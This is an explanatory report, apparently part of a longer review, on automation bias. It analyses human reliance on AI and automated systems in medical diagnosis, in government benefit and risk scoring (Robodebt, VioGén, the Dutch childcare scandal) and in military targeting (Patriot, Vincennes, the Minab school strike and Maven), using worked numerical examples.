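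The balance depends on how many cancers the AI marks. If *h* is that share, AI support helps overall in this example when

11*h* > 32(1 − *h*),

that is, when *h* is above about 74%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on past scans. It gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared later as interval cancers. The software is therefore weakest on many of the cancers that radiologists also miss. Some of these were probably not visible on the scan at all, so neither could have found them.

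A hospital can't assume that its own software is as good as the software in the trial. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. In the independent test that Sánchez describes, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. If staff relaxed when such a system gave no alert, they could easily do worse with it than without it, though that test did not measure how staff behaved.

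The kind of advice may also matter. Radiologists in MASAI saw marks they could check by looking at one spot, whereas those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw a finished rating. Sánchez suggests that doctors gain most when the output points to something they can easily check. No study in the review tested this directly.

### Diagnosis with a language model

A diagnosis from a language model is harder to check than a mark on a scan because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The margin of error for the doctors' gain runs from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible,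 but most of the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it. They may have dismissed good suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test which.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested how errors in AI advice affect doctors' reasoning. They gave 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those with unaltered advice.

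AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors scored 14 percentage points lower. It wrongly calls the gap a "reduction from AI exposure". Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors. If the scores cover all six cases, the drop on the three with errors was probably larger than 14 points.

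The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to protect these doctors from automation bias. The newsletter also concludes that training does not overcome the bias, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. They might have done just as badly, or much worse.

In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors gained little from using a model that was usually right, while those studied by Qazi and colleagues became less accurate when they used one that was often wrong. Telling doctors to trust AI more would help the first group but harm the second, so both groups needed a way to tell good advice from bad.

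### Pathologists under time pressure

Participants in most of these experiments give a category or a diagnosis, but those in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gave a number, so the study could measure how far they moved towards the advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images on their own, and at least two weeks later did so again with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

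The experts did better overall with AI, but in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so it does not measure how often experts followed wrong advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images and the experts had been right on half of those, only 70 estimates could have changed from right to wrong after wrong advice, and the 38 that changed would be more than half of them. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People often give a different answer to the same image two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

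It may seem odd that the experts improved overall, when their complete switches to the AI's view spoiled more estimates than they corrected. The likely reason is that most of the benefit came from smaller moves. An expert who says 30% and sees an AI estimate of 50% may settle on 40%. If the truth is 42%, her error falls from 12 points to 2. As with the insurance assessors, averaging two estimates removes some of the noise. A common measure of such moves is

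weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The expert in this example scores 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. They also cite a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk, who moved 54% of the way towards an AI's advice on average.

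Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 40%, an expert correctly estimates it, and the AI estimates 65%. With enough time, she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 and answers 50%. Under time pressure, she gives it a weight of 0.48 and answers 52%. Each answer counts as one overturned judgement, so a hospital that only counted such cases would not notice that time pressure had made the errors larger.

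AI support also made up for some of the accuracy that experts lost under time pressure when they worked alone. Relying on the AI under time pressure therefore helped on average, although it did more harm when the AI was wrong. More experienced experts and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less.

### Measuring how much the AI changed

Agreement with an AI system is a poor measure of reliance on it, so *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring influence, or how far the system's output changes a person's decision or their confidence in that decision. The paper applies its measures to four studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions on MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely.

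One of their measures compares two outcomes of disagreement in which the AI is right. Let *d* be the number of cases in which the doctor wrongly keeps her own answer, *b* the number in which she rightly switches, and *N* the total number of cases. The ratio of the odds is

[*d*/(*N* − *d*)] / [*b*/(*N* − *b*)].

If a doctor wrongly keeps her answer in 20 of 100 cases and rightly switches in 4, the odds ratio is 6. A value above 1 means she keeps her mistakes more often than she lets the AI correct them. A second ratio, for cases in which the AI is wrong, shows whether doctors give up correct answers more often than they keep them.

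On MRI scans, the ratio for keeping one's own answer was 6.94, and doctors mostly failed to benefit from good advice. On X-rays, the AI had the most influence of the four. A hospital that looked only at how often doctors agreed with the AI might warn its MRI readers about over-reliance when they relied on it too little.

### Does regular use of AI reduce skill?

Doctors who do well with AI may still do worse when it is switched off. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the main measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed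 cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI software. As Sánchez reports, the study covered 795 examinations from the three months before and 648 from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

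Lost skill is one possible cause, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients could have been healthier. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones, a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 42% to 12% would lower the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% without any loss of skill. Such a large change seems unlikely in a few months, and the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the examinations. But they could adjust only for recorded differences, and several smaller changes in patients, season or workload could together have lowered the rate.

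Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills but looked less carefully because they had come to expect the software to alert them. In that case, they might recover quickly once they were used to working without it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI and test them again later.

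Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no second study that measured the effect directly. The review excluded preprints, and one person chose the studies, so it may have missed some.

The MASAI trial provides limited evidence on whether radiologists who use AI get worse at reading scans without it. Before each session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the group without AI, so they kept practising unaided. In the group without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as in the screening programme before the trial. Their unaided reading therefore shows no sign of decline. A decline would have made AI look better in the comparison than it was. The result is weak evidence about radiologists who use AI for every scan.

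How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is on, the smaller of the two gains, and regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if doctors use AI in more than 40% of examinations. A hospital that uses it in nearly all examinations would keep most of the gain, but a doctor who trains there and moves to a clinic without the software would bring only the loss of skill.

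## What went wrong when governments automated decisions about people?

Governments have failed in two different ways. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials removed most human judgement from the recovery of welfare debts and applied a faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. In Spain and the Netherlands, authorities used software to score people's risk, and the officials involved did not reliably prevent harm from bad scores.

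### How Robodebt turned annual pay into fortnightly debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, and employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. When the two didn't match, the department might have overpaid the recipient.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the department used to handle these mismatches. Each year compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for details.

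The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. To do this cheaply, the department had software compare the two sets of records and asked each person to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software raised a debt.

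Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 in pay over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

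Now compare her with someone who earned the same A$26,000 during his 13 fortnights on benefit and declared none of it.

| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings in each benefit fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Overpayment found by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

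The annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so no calculation based on it alone can tell these two people apart. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in *The Conversation* by the expert who studied averaging for the Commission, points out that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

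Robodebt used a simple rule, not machine learning, and did not estimate anyone's risk of fraud. The Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called it "extremely rigid" because it kept applying the same rules until a person changed them. The same pay figures always produced the same debt, so its errors were systematic bias rather than random noise.

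### Shifting the burden of proof

Robodebt shifted the job of finding evidence from officers to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

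Many people never had a real chance to object. The department wrote to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging, according to the department's figures in the Commission's overview. The department had begun sending 20,000 letters a week a few months earlier, without first properly evaluating the pilot. Its officers used to review that many files in a year.

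The savings depended on this shift, because the department no longer paid an officer to look for payslips. The people it wrote to bore most of the harm from any mistake. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so someone who suspected an error could not easily find it.

### Would a human reviewer have prevented it?

Having a person approve each debt would not have been enough. The department ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, and staff still relied on the employer's figure if the recipient did not respond. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives the same wrong answer whether a clerk or a computer does it. The old reviews protected people because officers looked for evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight and had the time and legal powers to get it.

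Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

Nor was the problem that nobody had noticed the error. The main warnings in the Commission's overview begin before the scheme did.

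| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary. |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and the main body for welfare charities described demonstrably wrong debts. | Ministers defended the scheme and maintained that the system had not changed. |
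| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, an independent investigator of government agencies, examined the scheme's legality. | Officials gave him a new internal advice in favour of averaging. He reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it. |
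| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. | The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. |

Automation made the damage much larger, but officials also hid or ignored the evidence that would have stopped it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of six officials referred to the Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

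### What Robodebt cost

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement lets close relatives and partners claim if such a death caused them a recognised psychiatric illness.

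Some people whose debts were unlawful had still been overpaid. When officials later recalculated those debts from better evidence, the new figure was at least as large as the amount already recovered, and the settlement puts these people in a separate category. Some of the 433,000 people therefore did owe money, but officials could not tell which ones by averaging.

The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel unpaid debts, and then agreed to pay about A$112 million in compensation. Documents the Commission later published led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered to share it. After the company that funded the case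 takes its A$35 million, that leaves an average of about A$3,500 each, although payments will vary widely.

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. According to The New Daily, the scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations and published rules that outside experts could check. Publishing Robodebt's rule might have helped a great deal, because the error is easy to see when someone works through an example. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems.

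More than three years later, Australia still has no such framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop one. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026 (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). An article on her site, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own plan.

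### When Spanish police keep the score

Spain's VioGén system leaves the decision with a person, at least formally. Since 2007, police who receive a report of violence by a partner or former partner have answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. The software turns the answers into a risk level.

That level determines how the police protect the woman. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that at the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The police also send the level to the prosecutors and judges who will handle her case, so an error can influence several later decisions.

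Spanish police officers may change the risk level that the VioGén software assigns, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to the software. It studied VioGén from outside by reverse engineering, after the Spanish ministry took no action on its offers of an internal audit.

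This agreement rate doesn't show how often officers follow a wrong level. Assuming they never change a correct level, they could be catching every error if VioGén is right in 95% of cases, but they must be keeping half of the wrong levels if it is right in 90%, and three-quarters if it is right in 80%.

It is also hard to find out how often a risk level is right. If the police guard a woman with a high risk level and nobody attacks her, the level may have been too high or the protection may have worked. An auditor who counted her case as a false alarm could recommend less protection for the women who benefit from it most.

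A low score can have fatal consequences. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports on the killing of a woman named Hemid and quotes her brother-in-law, now a guardian of two of her children: "The computer has no heart." Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the newspaper there would be more killings without it.

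Both could be right. Suppose 90,000 women are rated low risk and 1 in 30,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 are rated high risk and 1 in 2,000 of them is killed. Three women rated low risk and five rated high risk die. The system has correctly identified a group at 15 times the risk, yet more than a third of the victims were rated low risk. A death in the low-risk group therefore does not by itself show that the system ranks women badly. But López Ossorio's claim also needs evidence, such as a comparison with similar cases that officers assessed without the software.

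Investigators of a single death can still ask whether the officer knew something the questions left out, and whether he had the time and authority to act on it. If a woman describes a threat that fits none of the yes-or-no questions, only the officer can take it into account. An officer who accepts a low risk level despite that threat makes the kind of mistake human review is supposed to prevent.

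Spain overhauled its domestic violence system in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The problem of who can correct a score also arises in the Basque Country, which has its own tool for assessing partner violence. The authorities introduced it to make up for a lack of human experts, according to *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022). The same shortage makes it harder to find someone who can tell when the tool is wrong.

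### How a risk score contributed to the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a score at an earlier stage, to decide which parents to suspect. Their risk classification model scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

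Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government. Most of the accused were from low-income families. Ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes.

The score marked an application as more likely to be wrong. It could not establish fraud by itself, and the tax authorities were responsible for treating parents as fraudsters. But a biased score can cause unequal harm even if officials treat every file they open the same way.

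Suppose 10,000 Dutch citizens and 10,000 non-citizen residents apply, and 5% of each group make a false claim. Based on the scores, officials investigate 10% of the citizens and 30% of the non-citizens. Within each group, the score is no better than chance at finding false claims, so officials investigate 950 honest citizens and 2,850 honest non-citizens. If they wrongly accuse one in ten of these people, they make 95 false accusations against citizens and 285 against non-citizens. Honest non-citizens are three times as likely to be accused, even though no official has treated two files differently.

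The officials would also find 50 false claims by citizens and 150 by non-citizens. If they looked only at these counts, they could take them as proof that the model was right to consider citizenship, even though both groups were equally honest. To discover the mistake, they would have to check a random sample of applications from each group.

Other Dutch authorities have used similar methods. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the machine-learning model that the city of Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients, and concluded from tests that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. For people the city flagged, small errors had led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes discriminatory profiling by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. In May 2026 a commission urged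 the Netherlands to stop data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

Unlike Robodebt, which calculated debts, these systems estimate risk. But in both cases, authorities treated a reason to investigate someone as evidence against them. A mismatch between two records or a high risk score can justify asking for a payslip, but cannot show what is on it.

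### When officials overrule the score

Officials sometimes overrule automated systems. Spanish police change the risk level in about 1 case in 20, and Australian tribunal members rejected debts based on averaged income. Judges can also overrule risk scores, so a court that adopts the scores may not get the gains simulated for New York.

Overruling can correct errors, but it can also bring back the inconsistency that the system was meant to remove. Suppose a tool always gives the same yes-or-no recommendation for the same case, and each of two judges overrules it at random with probability *v*. The chance that they reach the same decision is

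(1 − *v*)² + *v*².

If two judges get the same yes-or-no recommendations from a tool and never overrule them, they always agree. If each independently overrules the tool 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases, and at 30% they agree on only 58%. Defendants are then treated less consistently, even though the tool's recommendations are as consistent as before.

Real judges don't overrule scores at random, and they can make the same exceptions for good reasons. If a score misses the fact that a defendant is in hospital, two attentive judges will both consider that fact, and their decisions will be consistent as well as more accurate. Decisions become less consistent when one judge would make an exception that another would not.

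Officials may also show selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. They may then overrule the tool more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose software examines 1,000 honest benefit claims from each of two groups and wrongly flags 50 in each. An official who considers the first group trustworthy reviews its flags carefully and clears 40, but he clears only 20 in the second group. That leaves 10 false accusations in the first group and 30 in the second.

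In this example, the software makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, and every change the official makes is an improvement. He cuts false accusations from 100 to 40, so someone who only counted his corrections would think he was a good reviewer. An audit of the software alone would find no bias between the groups. The unequal treatment appears only when someone compares his decisions on similar flags across the two groups.

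The same can happen with leniency. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, all with the same risk score, and a judge releases 30 from the first and 10 from the second. She might have a good reason for each release, such as a defendant's steady job or a family who will bring him to court. But if she looks for such reasons more often in the first neighbourhood, 70 people from there end up in jail and 90 from the second, even though they all had the same score.

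A judge who departs from the score isn't always making a mistake, however, because she may have aims the score doesn't measure. She may release a 19-year-old with a high score because she thinks jail would do him lasting harm. If he then failed to appear, his absence would count against her in records of missed court dates, but those records wouldn't include any harm she had spared him.

A court can examine this only if it records the recommendation, the judge's decision and, where they differ, her reason. It can then apply Meehl's test for clinicians to her predictions, which requires her to be right in most of the cases where she rejects the forecast. For exceptions based on mercy or fairness, the court should instead check whether she makes them for everyone in the same position.

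## What part has reliance on AI played in military targeting?

Trust in automated systems has contributed to fatal targeting mistakes, usually along with bad data, haste and weak checks. In 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had misclassified as missiles. In 2026 an American strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation say over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, but nothing published so far establishes that AI chose the school as a target.

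### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in flight, and its software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

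The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was coming for them. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the American army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board also considered the software's criteria for recognising such missiles too broad. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust the software.

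A crew facing a large missile attack has good reason to work this way, because it has no time to study each object. In Iraq, however, nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Suppose software recognises every missile but mistakes 1 in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile. If 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights pass the batteries, about one alarm in 1,000 is false. With 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, half of the 20 alarms are false. A crew trained for the first situation will trust the same software far too much in the second.

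In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) names automation bias as a primary cause. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew fired despite contrary data such as the plane's size.

### How a school stayed on a target list

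The crews in these cases had minutes at most. In Minab, the United States hit a fixed site that it had classified as military for years.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the military base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

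*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article from March carried by the Oman Observer, says that intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against recent imagery. It suggests that this entry was out of date because Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data. The New York Times later reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is difficult to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image that was seven years old in 2026 would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. Either the image was older than that or the officials could not make out these features.

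The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The military had only days to assess and approve these targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school compound.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to the California television station KEYT.

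A short timetable doesn't by itself explain why nobody looked at a recent picture. Suppose it takes half an hour to compare one target with current imagery. Checking a thousand targets would then take 500 hours, or just over two days for 20 analysts working 12-hour days. The checks may take longer in practice, but the government also chose when to attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets differs from a rush in the middle of combat, particularly when a country starts the operation by choice.

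### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and radar signals, for military planners. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can now have the system list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It can also suggest which unit should attack and with what weapon. Claude, Anthropic's language model, works within the system and summarises documents, but according to the New York Times it does not directly create targets.

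In terms of the four functions in the loan example, Maven gathers information, analyses it and recommends an action, and a person is supposed to choose. This makes it decision support, although an officer who can identify a target and order a strike with a few clicks may not consider the choice for long.

Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If they are right, Maven helped to put the site near the top of the list, but people had labelled it as military long before. Klare writes that the school "had been added to an AI-generated target list", citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, but he also says it is unclear whether AI played any role in the strike. His description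 conflicts with *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* by Albergotti (2026), published by Semafor. Albergotti's military sources thought the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

### Many approvals, one old record

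People approved the target several times. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed it, and officials say confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

Several reviews are a strong protection only if the reviewers can notice different things. Suppose 10 of 1,000 database entries are wrong, and each reviewer catches half of the errors they can see. If all 10 errors are visible and the reviewers work independently, four reviews leave fewer than one error on average. But if 8 of the 10 errors show up only in a recent satellite image, and every reviewer works from the old record, all four reviews will miss those 8.

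| Number of reviews | Errors left if all 10 are visible | Errors left if 8 are invisible in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8.1 |

Further reviews of the same record would never bring the number of errors below 8, but a single check against new imagery that found 90% of those remaining would bring it below 1. Correlation neglect can make the problem worse if a lawyer counts three specialists' approvals as independent confirmations.

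One group of specialists, whose job was to look for civilians, did not review the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of its staff for reducing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The rules did not require these specialists to review the site, but officials told Bloomberg that such a review could have reduced the risk.

### Conflicting accounts of the software

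In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to have resulted from new technology, Klare reports. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings, or not added it to the database.

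Bloomberg's sources agreed about the old data but added that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

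NDTV writes that over-reliance on AI "was behind" the Iran school strike. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a later Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, says more cautiously that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The cautious version fits the evidence better, since the classification was already wrong before Maven processed it. Both rely on anonymous officials describing a report that the public can't read.

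According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to verify old intelligence again, but staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Dismissing a correct warning is under-reliance, nearly the opposite of over-relying on a system by waiting for a warning that never comes.

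Both accounts could be true if they concern different systems or different people, but they call for different remedies. If Maven never checked the age of its data, its users needed to know that, or needed software that did check. If staff saw alerts and dismissed them, more alerts would help little unless staff also had the time and the duty to respond. Records of which warnings appeared for this site, and who dismissed them, could show what happened.

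The government has not published such records. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections. Both chambers of Congress had draft provisions to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, noted that the strike still had not been explained.

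Outside bodies have reached conclusions about the strike without the report. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A later United Nations investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Both conclusions concern what the military should have checked, so they don't depend on how much its staff trusted Maven.

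### Is it a mistake to blame AI?

Crootof argues that if the public blames a computer for Minab, the officials who removed protections against civilian harm escape scrutiny. She points to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. In both, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that they were attacking a legitimate target. The military knew how to reduce such mistakes. From 2022 it adopted a plan and a formal policy on civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry them out, but the next administration dismantled most of this work.

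Her argument is strongest on what would have happened without AI. The database entry would still have been wrong, the analysts' remarks would still have been in an unconnected system, and a human planner could have picked the same site from the same list.

One reply is that misplaced trust in the software was part of the institution's failure. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 targets to approve and knows that about 1% of the entries are outdated. She believes that Maven catches nine in ten of these, so she expects only one to remain and may sensibly decide to spend her time elsewhere. If Maven doesn't check for outdated entries at all, ten remain. She reasoned well from a false belief, which her employer should have corrected by telling staff what the system does not check.

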